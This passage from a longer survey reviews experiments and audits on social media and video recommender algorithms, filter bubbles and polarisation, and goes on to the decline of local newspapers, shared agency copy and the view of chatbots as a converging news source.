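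The pattern fits poorly with a filter bubble, which would give each side more of its own opinions. The conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. Activists were an exception, because the algorithm gave a bigger boost to those who agreed with the user. A single company's feed that leans one way for everybody is closer to what Democrats suspected of the Associated Press in 1876. This does not show that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted the lean. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the company.

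### Why the asymmetry matters

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts that people followed. People who moved to the algorithmic feed began following more of the conservative activists it showed them. At the end of the seven weeks, 11.7 per cent of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

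An experiment that turns off a social media algorithm can miss changes the algorithm made before the experiment began. Suppose the algorithm introduces someone to five activists and she follows them. When an experimenter turns the algorithm off, the activists stay in her feed. If the experimenter then finds that she thinks like people still using the algorithm, this doesn't show that the algorithm has no effect, because it may already have changed all of them.

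This weakens the Facebook result on chronological feeds in particular, since that experiment switched off an algorithm people had used for years, and the corresponding half of the X experiment also found nothing. It explains less about the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, who moved posts down the feed even when they came from friends and pages participants had chosen to follow, though opinions people had already formed might still have outlasted that change. Nyhan and colleagues could also rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed shifts as small as those on X, which were about 0.08 to 0.12.

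None of this proves that Facebook's algorithm changed anybody's politics. Facebook users mostly follow people they know, and nobody has published a similar experiment that switches its algorithm on. Studies that paid people to leave Facebook provide some indirect evidence, but leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. A 2018 study found that leaving reduced political polarisation. Another, before the 2020 election, found a drop in net votes for Trump that fell short of the researchers' preset threshold for significance.

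The asymmetry may also have arisen simply because the two halves of the experiment involved different kinds of people. Users on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got the same result, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality. Many of these users had probably seen the algorithmic feed before turning it off, so even their results do not show the effect of a first encounter. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and X, like Meta, could change its software without telling anyone.

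### Moving hostile posts up and down

The experiments on Facebook and X changed many things in a feed at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a server, where a large language model scored the political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

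The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, beginning with a three-day baseline in which feeds were unchanged. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 took part in an experiment that moved hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 in one that added more of them. In each experiment, a control group kept its usual feed.

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by 2.1 degrees among people who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 degrees among those who saw more. Piccardi and colleagues equated this to about three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Both confidence intervals came close to zero. Participants reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer hostile posts,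 but that difference had gone by the final survey.

The result suggests that the tone of posts matters more for affective polarisation than whether they come from one's own side. It does not contradict the null results, since a two-degree effect is probably about a tenth of a standard deviation. It shows what a feed could do if someone designed it that way, and X's own algorithm may have a larger or smaller effect. Participants had to use X in a desktop browser, and the researchers left out people whose feeds contained hardly any politics.

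### Recommenders built to match readers' politics

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, created a filter bubble that they could control. They collected thousands of German and American news articles about migration and asked several thousand people to rate some of them. They then invited 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans to read about five articles each. One group got recommendations of articles that people with similar politics had liked. Another got an equal mix of articles liked by people with similar politics and articles liked by people with different politics. A third got random articles.

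Recommendations that matched people's politics made their views on migration slightly more extreme in both Germany and the United States. For people in the political centre, the increase was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect seemed to disappear among people who were already far to the left or right, though the difference between moderates and others was not statistically significant. These recommendations did not change people's dislike of other parties. The balanced recommendations reduced that dislike among German moderates but had no significant effect in the United States.

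What people read depended on their own choices as well as on the software. Left-leaning Americans chose an average of 4.5 agreeable articles out of five from the matched recommendations, compared with 1.2 from random lists. They chose almost as many, 4.4, from the balanced recommendations, although only half of those articles were agreeable. Right-leaning Americans chose 4.8 from the matched lists but only 2.0 from the balanced ones, so the design of the list mattered much more for them.

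This experiment comes closer than the others to testing Pariser's original claim, and it supports a weaker version of it. But it lasted one sitting, covered one subject and hid the names of the newspapers. Real feeds mix news with sport and family photographs, which may dilute the effect, while years of use may strengthen it. Ludwig and colleagues stress that their results do not show whether any real platform builds such a bubble.

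Simulations allow longer tests but replace readers with rules. In *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025), Wang, Huang and Sang ran seven news recommenders through repeated rounds on Norwegian and Microsoft news data, and most offered fewer topics as the rounds went on. The software also simulated the clicks, so the results don't account for real readers getting bored and looking elsewhere.

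Readers who know how a feed works do not always look elsewhere for other views. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election. The largest group, mostly younger people, knew a good deal about how Facebook selects posts but also reported a strong preference for views like their own. The respondents chose to take part and described their own feeds, which the researchers did not check.

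Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, gave readers a control much like the political slider that Negroponte imagined in 1995. Half of their 102 American participants could see what a news recommender had inferred about their politics and interests, and correct it with sliders. The other half could only vote articles up or down. Among people whose lists began with highly partisan articles, those with sliders were more likely to move towards the centre, but some people who began near the centre used the sliders to move away from it. In both groups, the articles became less politically varied with continued use.

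## Tests of YouTube and TikTok, 2019–2026

X's algorithm seems to have had a lasting effect partly through the accounts that people followed, but people can spend an hour on TikTok or YouTube without following anyone, watching whatever comes next. If personalised recommendations narrow what people see or pull them towards extreme politics, researchers should have their best chance of detecting this on video apps.

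### Why video suits personalisation

A newspaper reader has to pick a headline, and a Facebook user has to stop scrolling. TikTok starts each video as soon as it loads, and YouTube's autoplay function plays the next suggestion when a video ends, so a viewer who does nothing accepts the recommendation.

Video also gives the software more data about each viewer. For *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded two people as they watched 1,719 short videos. They liked 6.5 per cent of the videos and commented on or shared 0.3 per cent, but almost every video produced a watch time. The newspaper editors Tarde described had to wait for cancelled subscriptions to learn what their readers disliked.

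YouTube uses these signals mainly to attract more users, keep them watching longer and bring them back, according to *Exploring YouTube’s Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*. The company's chief product officer has said that 70 per cent of the videos people watch on YouTube come through recommendations, a figure that *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) repeats. This probably includes many videos from channels that viewers already subscribed to, since subscriptions strongly affect what YouTube recommends.

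Watching videos may also affect recommendations less than people assume. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), automated accounts watched large numbers of left-wing or right-wing election videos, but TikTok hardly adjusted their feeds to match. The paper also cites an estimate that only 30 to 50 per cent of a TikTok feed matches the user's known interests. *Tubes and bubbles topological confinement of YouTube recommendations* (2020) reached a similar conclusion from earlier research, which found that narrowing came mostly from users' explicit choices, such as subscriptions.

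### The rabbit hole

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube's recommendations seemed to "constantly up the stakes". After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube recommended white supremacist rants, and after videos about jogging it recommended videos about ultramarathons. Writers soon called such a path a rabbit hole. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish a rabbit hole from a filter bubble because its recommendations become more extreme over time as well as matching a person's tastes.

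Early audits seemed to support Tufekci. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined 349 channels and the comments of nearly six million users. People who commented on mildly radical channels often went on to comment on more extreme "alt-right" ones, and YouTube recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the milder ones. But it did not recommend them directly from mainstream news, and the researchers could not tell from the comments whether recommendations or curiosity had led people to the more extreme channels. Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev concluded in 2019 that YouTube favoured mainstream channels over radical ones, but most studies found otherwise. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, counts six studies out of seven that linked recommendations to extremist material.

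YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and later announced that people were spending 50 per cent less time on recommended videos that came close to breaking its rules. Nobody can now test the old system, so Tufekci may have been right about the YouTube of 2018 even if later tests find no rabbit holes.

### Accounts that always accept the next video

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran the largest audit since then, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They created 100,000 automated accounts and had each one watch 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece. They then recorded each account's home page and had the account play a chain of YouTube's suggestions.

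The home pages looked much like filter bubbles. The top suggestion came from the account's own side 77 per cent of the time for far-left accounts and 82 per cent for far-right ones. Like-minded videos became only slightly more extreme along the chains, which therefore did not look much like rabbit holes. On a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), the average like-minded video moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for far-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for far-right ones. Suggestions from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2 per cent of the total to 2.5 per cent after ten videos, and 36 per cent of accounts were shown at least one. These channels included QAnon conspiracy theorists and white nationalists, but also socialists and religious conservatives.

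Like-minded videos could come from different sources. The researchers trained some accounts only on the left-leaning news channel MSNBC and others only on Fox News. The top suggestion almost always matched the channel's politics, but only 23 of the 184 suggestions on the MSNBC accounts' home pages came from MSNBC itself, and 21 of 176 on the Fox accounts' pages came from Fox. These home pages would therefore have seemed varied if judged by their channels but narrow if judged by their political slant.

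Haroon and colleagues also concluded that YouTube leans right, but Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues concluded the opposite in the same year, in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023). The dispute depends partly on where researchers place the centre. Haroon and colleagues scored each video by which politicians and commentators the people who tweeted it followed, so a video was at the centre if those people followed equal numbers on each side. Placing the centre elsewhere could reverse the conclusion even if YouTube’s recommendations stayed the same. A single left-right scale may also be inadequate outside the United States. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), on the French presidential campaign of 2022, notes that most audits have relied on the American two-party scale. It argues that parties at both extremes gain because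 their style of communication suits a system that ranks by engagement.

### Counterfactual bots

An automated account that follows every suggestion shows where the suggestions lead, but not whether the person it imitates would have watched better videos without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) found a way to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

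Suppose Eve watches 60 videos, 30 of them far-right, and then another 60, 36 of them far-right. Two automated accounts watch her first 60 videos, so YouTube has the same record of both accounts. One account then watches Eve's next 60 videos. The other always plays the top suggestion instead, and 24 of its next 60 videos are far-right.

A researcher comparing the two accounts can see that Eve watched 12 more far-right videos than she would have by accepting every suggestion, a difference Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute to her preferences. A researcher with only Eve's history would see her far-right viewing rise from 50 to 60 per cent and might blame the software. A researcher with only the second account might also blame it, because 40 per cent of the videos YouTube gave that account were still far-right, far more than a new visitor would get.

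The real histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers chose 125 histories, most of them from the roughly 1 per cent who watched far-right videos heavily. Three accounts copied each history for 60 videos, then followed YouTube's suggestions instead. One played the top suggestion beside the video, another a random suggestion from the same list, and the third a random suggestion from the home page.

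All three kinds of account ended up watching videos that were less partisan than those watched by the people they had copied. The gap was tiny for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. It was largest for the accounts that chose from the home page. A smaller test with far-left histories gave similar results.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing its most partisan viewers toward more partisan videos, but it does not show what they would have watched without recommendations. Eve probably found many of her 36 videos by picking from the suggestions on her screen. The study compares choosing from a list with accepting whatever is at the top of it, and the list may still have made far-right videos easier to find. The researchers also count whatever Eve likes at the start as her own taste, even if years of suggestions gave it to her. Switching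 off X's algorithm could similarly miss effects the algorithm had already had.

In a second experiment, accounts that had watched the same videos as a far-right viewer switched to those a centrist had watched. The suggestions beside the video lost their far-right slant within about 30 videos, whether the account had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos before the switch. The home page changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. A viewer can therefore leave far-right recommendations behind fairly quickly by watching something else. The accounts compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers could not rule out that YouTube would respond differently to viewing at a normal pace.

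### Who watches extremist channels

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube between July and December 2020 and which suggestions they saw beside each video.

Only 6.1 per cent of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and people who subscribed to at least one such channel accounted for 85 per cent of the views. About 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on these channels. That is about seven people, so any description of the heaviest viewers is tentative. Many viewers arrived through links on other sites.

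Most participants had answered questions about women and race in a 2018 survey, two years before the extension recorded anything. From those answers, the researchers' model predicted that people with the least hostile views of women would spend about five seconds a week on extremist channels and people with the most hostile views 51 minutes, though the margin of error was very wide. Participants held these attitudes before the recorded viewing, but some may have formed them after earlier viewing, and Chen and colleagues accept that YouTube may have radicalised some of them before 2019.

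YouTube's recommendations seldom introduced people to extremist channels or to a looser group that Chen and colleagues call "alternative". Only 3 per cent of people who subscribed to neither kind of channel watched one of their videos after a recommendation. When people were already watching an extremist video, however, 41 per cent of the suggestions beside it were for other extremist videos. Chen and colleagues call their count of rabbit holes a lower bound, and 3 per cent of YouTube's audience would be a great many people.

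The gap between this 3 per cent and the 36 per cent of automated accounts that encountered a problematic channel is an example of what researchers call the "amplification paradox". As *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) explains, audits suggest that recommenders promote extreme content, but real users rarely watch it unless it suits their tastes. Automated accounts that play every suggestion show what a viewer could reach, whereas Chen and colleagues measured what real viewers reached.

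### Four experiments on a copy of YouTube

Neither method shows whether the videos change anyone's mind. Liu and colleagues tested this with 8,883 Americans on a site built to look like YouTube. In three experiments, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, chose the next from four suggestions, and continued for up to five videos. The researchers took the suggestions from YouTube's own lists but altered the mix. Some people always got two suggestions from each side of the issue. Others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not.

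The slanted lists changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower with slanted lists than with balanced ones, and among liberals it was 6 points higher. The lists hardly changed people's opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only two reliable shifts came in one experiment on the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had begun with a conservative video moved 0.05. The lists had no consistent effect on dislike of the other party or trust in the media.

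A fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly. The researchers gave 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates moved slightly towards whichever side their videos took, however extreme the videos were. The researchers had to build the series because the suggestions they collected from YouTube did not become more extreme, and extreme videos led, on average, to slightly milder ones.

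People watched for only 23 minutes on average, while Tufekci was writing about habits that last for years. Liu and colleagues note that the typical persuasion experiment published in the same journal over the previous decade lasted 101 seconds, and that many such experiments changed opinions. Those results suggest that brief exposure can matter, but they don't test a theory about slow change. Liu and colleagues say that they cannot rule out effects over months or years.

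The groups' viewing also differed less than lists split three to one and two to two suggest. Each list was based on the last video, so choosing a video from the other side reversed the slant of the next list. Someone clicking at random would have chosen videos from the first video's side about 62 per cent of the time on the slanted lists and 50 per cent on the balanced ones, a difference of about half a video over four choices. The observed difference was also 12 points among conservatives, but only a quarter of a video among liberals.

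Ludwig and colleagues found that matched lists of news articles made readers' views slightly more extreme, but they had changed people's reading far more. The two results can both be true if a small change in what someone reads or watches has no measurable effect in one sitting and a large change has a slight one.

### Playing the news in a background tab

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) altered the watch histories of people using the real site. For two weeks, a browser extension silently played a video from a mainstream news organisation in a hidden tab every ten minutes. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning one. The analysis covered 1,188 people, including a control group and a group who saw a banner about the benefits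 of following the news.

Before the experiment, news made up 7.9 per cent of recommendations and 4.5 per cent of viewing in the group whose records the extension later changed. During the experiment, these shares rose to 16.4 and 18.7 per cent. In the week after it ended, news still made up 19.0 per cent of recommendations, but its share of viewing fell to 8.7 per cent. The banner had no measurable effect. News and political videos also became more politically mixed, especially for conservatives.

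YouTube's users seem to have been easy-going, like the network viewers Prior described. They ignored advice to watch the news but watched it when it appeared in front of them. However, news had already made up a larger share of what YouTube offered them than of what they watched.

Watching more news did not affect participants' ability to tell true political statements from false ones, or their affective polarisation. They watched only about one more news video per day of use, so large changes would have been surprising. The participants were also frequent YouTube users who had agreed to install tracking software.

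### Politics and cooking on TikTok

On TikTok, the subject of the videos can matter more than their slant. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 automated accounts through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model judged each video from its description and soundtrack. If the video matched the account's assigned interest and opinion, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it within a second or two.

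Thirty-two of the accounts began by watching 25 videos on one disputed subject. Each subject had eight accounts, four on each side. The researchers also programmed all 32 to show an interest in cooking videos. Over the next 15 days, the accounts received very different numbers of videos about their subjects.

| Subject | Videos on that subject in the eight accounts' feeds |
|---|---|
| American politics | 5,117 |
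| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Politics filled 60 to 80 per cent of the feeds of accounts that had started with it. In the other feeds cooking gradually took over, which someone worried about vaccine misinformation might welcome. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, because hashtags about vaccines were roughly as popular as those about American politics. Their design may explain some of it, since an account that sees few vaccine videos has few chances to like one, while every cooking video it likes can bring it more cooking. Chaney and colleagues found the same kind of loop in their simulations.

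Accounts that liked videos from only one side of American politics were shown mostly videos from that side, and the balance did not shift over time. Four accounts that liked videos from both sides were shown mainly left-leaning ones, and the left-leaning share grew slightly. Audits during the 2024 presidential campaign had found that TikTok favoured the right. Both results could be correct, because the supply of popular political videos changes with events.

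Some users suspect TikTok of hiding one side's videos, a suspicion closer to the old complaint against the Associated Press than to the fear of a filter bubble. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tracked the hourly reach of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts on three contested subjects and found no sign of moderate or large suppression of either side, though it could have missed a small effect.

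### Narrowing and escape on Chinese platforms

Zhao and colleagues measured variety by subject instead of politics. They trained one model on each of two users' habits, then had both models watch videos on new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. After 800 videos, the number of categories in every 50 suggestions had fallen by 20 per cent for one model and 40 per cent for the other.

Any recommender would narrow a new user's feed to some extent as it learned about them. The researchers did not compare the accounts with what the two people would have chosen for themselves, and those choices might have narrowed too. A narrower range of categories is also weak evidence of political division, since someone whose feed has shrunk to comedy and football has lost variety but has not joined a hostile camp.

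They then tested how easily an account could escape its profile. After 400 videos, the model spent another 400 lingering on the kinds of video it had skipped and skipping those it had watched. The escape score measures how much the mix of categories changed between the two periods, from 0 if the mix stayed the same to 1 if the periods had no category in common. A feed that goes from half comedy and half science to half comedy and half music scores 0.5. The score is the same quantity as I(S;U) in the equation for variety, with categories in place of sources and the account's two periods in place of two readers.

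| Platform | Escape score, first user's model | Escape score, second user's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Douyin (TikTok's Chinese counterpart) | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Even on Bilibili, reversing every habit changed the feed about as much as replacing a third of it would have. On Douyin, the feed of the second user's model barely changed. Its score may reflect little more than chance, because two samples from an unchanged feed would also differ. With a hundred categories and 400 videos in each period, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.09.

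YouTube's suggestions beside the video changed much faster in the test by Hosseinmardi and colleagues. But their accounts switched to watching what a real centrist had watched, which gave YouTube a clear new interest to match, and the researchers measured political slant. The Chinese results come from only two users, so it is too early to rank the platforms.

### Language models as recommenders

Some of the researchers behind the counterfactual bots have since tested what happens when a language model orders YouTube's suggestions (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*). They took 9,848 short stretches of viewing by 97 Americans, along with the 30 suggestions YouTube had offered after each, and had GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 rank the suggestions by how well they suited the person's recent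 viewing. The main analysis covers right-leaning viewers, because the data contained too few left-leaning ones.

In YouTube's own order, a politically agreeable video had a 0.50 chance of ranking above one that was not, so position in the list was unrelated to the viewer's politics. The three language models' rankings raised that chance to between 0.59 and 0.71. They also matched the viewer's subjects better and reduced the political variety of the top ten. Two of the models ranked conspiratorial or extremist videos higher for people who had watched such videos before. GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and in a separate test it refused 590 of 600 requests to favour partisan content.

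A simpler program that ranked videos by the similarity of their text had much the same effect as the language models, since conservatives and liberals use different words. When the researchers separated subject from politics, the language models usually gave more weight to subject. On abortion and immigration, they ranked videos from the opposing side above videos from the viewer's own side about something else. On elections, where the subject is harder to define, they tended to favour videos that matched the viewer's politics.

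The researchers then also instructed the models to broaden the range of views and rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. All three models ranked such videos lower than YouTube had. They lost most of their advantage over YouTube in matching viewers' interests but still did at least as well. Political variety returned to about YouTube's level but not above it.

The models could only rearrange 30 videos that YouTube had already picked for each person, so an even order does not mean that the list was balanced. The software that labelled videos as conspiratorial or extreme was wrong about more than a third of those it flagged. No viewer saw the rearranged lists, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have watched the videos at the top.

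## Newspaper closures, reused copy and chatbots, 2020–2026

The experiments on X, Facebook and YouTube compared feeds, and hardly any traced who had gathered the information in them. In the same years, newspapers were closing and television stations were merging their newsrooms. Public debate had shifted to algorithms, but the number of original sources, which had worried the judges in the *Inter-Ocean* case, was still falling.

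### Fewer newsrooms

About 5,400 newspapers remained in the United States in 2026, 40 per cent fewer than in 2004, according to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) by the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, which counts newspapers every year. The initiative found that 170 had closed or merged between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week. The number of counties with no local source of news rose by 26 to 238. A 130-mile stretch across five counties in southern Illinois now has essentially no local journalism. The regional daily nearby has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

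Fischer (2026), in *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*, reports that the ten largest newspaper companies accounted for less than 10 per cent of these closures. Mid-sized private chains accounted for more than 40 per cent and small independent owners for about a third, when the price of newsprint had risen by 18 per cent. The ten largest companies own less than a quarter of local papers. This share does not show that chains have retreated since 1980, when they had more than 70 per cent of daily circulation, because it covers only ten companies and counts a village weekly as equal to a big-city daily.

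Ownership is much more concentrated in local television, where ten companies control 75 per cent of the 678 commercial newsrooms. The three largest, Gray, Nexstar and Sinclair, have 301. At least ten newsrooms disappeared through mergers in the first nine months or so of 2026. Nexstar had also agreed to buy Tegna, and 33 of Tegna's 48 newsrooms overlap geographically with Nexstar's. In the Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026), a former producer remembers Indianapolis around 2000 as having four viable television newsrooms, two print newsrooms and a couple of radio stations that covered news. Mergers and cuts have since made the city an example of the national trend.

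Britain also lost at least 265 local newspapers between 2005 and August 2020, according to the trade magazine *Press Gazette*. The Media Reform Coalition, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that three companies accounted for 90 per cent of national newspaper circulation, up from 71 per cent in 2015. Part of the rise came when the owner of the *Daily Mail* bought the *i* newspaper in 2019.

When a town loses its paper, people there usually keep following the news, but more of it is national. Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway found in 2018 that split-ticket voting, in which people back different parties for different offices, fell by 1.9 per cent in places where a newspaper had closed. They think that readers turned to national outlets, which present politics as a contest between two parties. If they are right, the loss of sources, the older worry, contributed to division, the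 newer one, because people in different towns came to follow more similar news and their votes divided more neatly by party. The effect is small, though, and places that lose newspapers may differ in other ways.

### The same text under many names

The fullest British study of how much newspapers rely on agency and publicity text is now old. Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin of Cardiff University compared 2,207 domestic news stories printed by five national newspapers in 2006 with agency reports and press releases. Agency copy supplied all or most of the text in 49 per cent of the stories, publicity material did in 19 per cent, and the two combined did in 60 per cent. The researchers could be confident in only 12 per cent of cases that the paper's own reporters had done all the work.

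Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud did a similar study by computer, using everything that French news media published online in 2013. Only about a third of the content was original, and a quarter of stories reappeared on another site within four minutes. Outlets with more original material tended to attract more readers, so copying did not entirely remove the reward for reporting. Neither study shows how common copying is today, and newsrooms have since lost staff. Poynter (2025) reports that American newspapers lost more than 270,000 jobs in two decades.

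Local television stations also share material. Researchers at the University of Delaware, whom Fischer cites, found duplicated news content in 39 per cent of American television markets in 2019. That figure includes markets with any duplication, so it does not measure how much of an average newscast was shared. Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain found that, compared with other stations in the same markets, stations that Sinclair bought in 2017 gave more time to national politics and less to local politics, and their coverage moved to the right.

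Some outlets exist only to carry somebody else's message. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 1,265 websites that looked like independent local news but had partisan backers, slightly more than the 1,213 websites of American daily newspapers. A few networks ran most of the partisan sites, so counting each site as a separate outlet would make local news appear to have doubled.

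Shared copy can also bring news to places that would otherwise have none, as it did for small papers in the 1860s. The Illinois state press foundation runs Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit service that supplies stories to outlets across the state. In October 2026 the service gained an affiliate for the southern counties, and students and freelancers do much of the affiliate's reporting. The Local News Initiative counted some 300 new local outlets in five years, most of them digital. According to Fischer, most of the new outlets are in cities, not in the rural areas that have lost the most papers.

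### Two chains drop the Associated Press

In March 2024 two newspaper chains decided to drop the Associated Press, an agency that newspapers had once gone to court to join. Gannett, which owned *USA Today* and more than 200 local papers and has since renamed itself USA Today Co., told its staff that it would stop using the agency's stories, photographs and video from 25 March but keep its election results. McClatchy, the owner of the *Miami Herald* and about thirty other papers, made a similar announcement the same week. Both wanted to save money. McClatchy said it was paying millions of dollars for material that served less than 1 per cent of its readers, and Gannett argued that its own newsrooms produced more journalism each day than the agency did.

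This reduces the amount of common copy in American papers, which critics of the old agency might have welcomed, but it probably adds less variety than that suggests. Gannett's papers can fill the gap with stories from *USA Today* and reports from Reuters, with which Gannett had signed a new agreement. Readers in Phoenix and Indianapolis would still see the same national story in their local papers, but it would come from the chain, and readers of papers outside the chain would no longer share it. In the equation for variety, the difference between readers of different chains rises a little, while the difference between readers within a chain stays small. This is inferred from the contracts, not measured from the papers' pages.

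The Associated Press could afford the loss because newspapers by then provided only about a tenth of its revenue. It had also found new customers. In 2023 it licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in January 2025 it agreed to supply a news feed for Google's Gemini. A reader whose local paper has dropped the agency may therefore still receive its reporting through a chatbot.

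### A few platforms and many creators

The companies that distribute news have become fewer and larger too. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories for its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). For the first time, social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news. On average, 54 per cent of people used them each week, compared with 52 per cent for television and 51 per cent for news organisations' own sites and apps. Use of the platforms did not grow much, but television and news sites have each lost about 12 or 13 percentage points since 2020. The share of people who get news only from social media and video doubled in that time, from 6 to 12 per cent.

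Facebook was the largest platform for news, used by 43 per cent of respondents, followed by YouTube with 34, Instagram with 26 and TikTok with 20. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google owns YouTube and the main search engine, so changes to either company's software can affect how many people see publishers' work. Meta said in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook, and the number of people who reported getting news there rose. Google's search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, after Google began putting AI-written summaries above its results. Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports a 50 per cent drop in traffic to local newspapers' websites.

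Individual creators have the opposite effect, because anybody with a phone can become one. About 27 per cent of people had seen news from creators who specialise in it during the previous week, or 46 per cent if entertainers who sometimes discuss current affairs are included. Only 13 per cent of all respondents felt that creators met most or all of their need for news, and 3 per cent that they met all of it. People who follow creators also use a larger number of established news brands than average.

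The survey records where people saw the news but not who gathered it. A creator may have interviewed a witness or may be reading a newspaper article aloud. In 2024 the Pew Research Center studied 500 popular American news influencers and found that 77 per cent had never worked for a news organisation. This suggests that creators add new voices but not necessarily new reporting, so it is impossible to tell how much they have reduced source concentration.

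### Media that converge and media that diverge

Chatbots have revived the older expectation that a common source will bring people's views together. Matthews calls a communication technology diverging if it drives people's pictures of reality apart, usually by giving them access to more varied accounts than before, and converging if it brings those pictures closer by giving most people similar accounts.

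His example of divergence is the printing press, which let Lutherans spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics could and let scholars compare several texts and notice where they contradicted one another. He also counts social media as a source of divergence. His best example of convergence is the three American television networks, and he thinks language models, the software behind chatbots, belong with them.

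Matthews came to this view partly through an argument on X in January 2026, after an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car. People who disagreed about whether she had tried to run the agent over asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to examine the video. Grok answered that she had not, although Elon Musk's company makes it and many of those asking wanted a different answer. He found that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar replies.

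The categories are not clear-cut, as Matthews admits. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out that the press also imposed a London standard on written English and made centralised states easier to run. Tarde likewise expected newspapers both to unite distant towns and to divide neighbours. Whether a technology makes people more alike depends on which people a researcher compares and on what. For news, the distinction is most useful when applied to one thing at a time, such as whether two people who ask the same question get the same answer.

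The philosopher Dan Williams developed the idea in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay of March 2026. He calls language models "a technocratising force" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*) that returns influence to experts, after social media had moved it towards the beliefs and preferences of the general public. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the essay, he thinks social media helped populists by showing voters that many others shared views the established media had kept out, and by making it easier to organise around those views, rather than by brainwashing people with false stories. In his view, chatbots would weaken that advantage.

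Williams compares chatbots with the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago. Lippmann argued that the modern world was too large for citizens to understand at first hand, and he wanted the bureaus to assemble the facts for them. In Williams's account, as Hvylya tells it, commercial companies have now built something like this by accident. But Lippmann imagined many bureaus serving separate government departments, while a handful of companies serve nearly all chatbot users, a difference that matters to anyone who fears uniform opinion.

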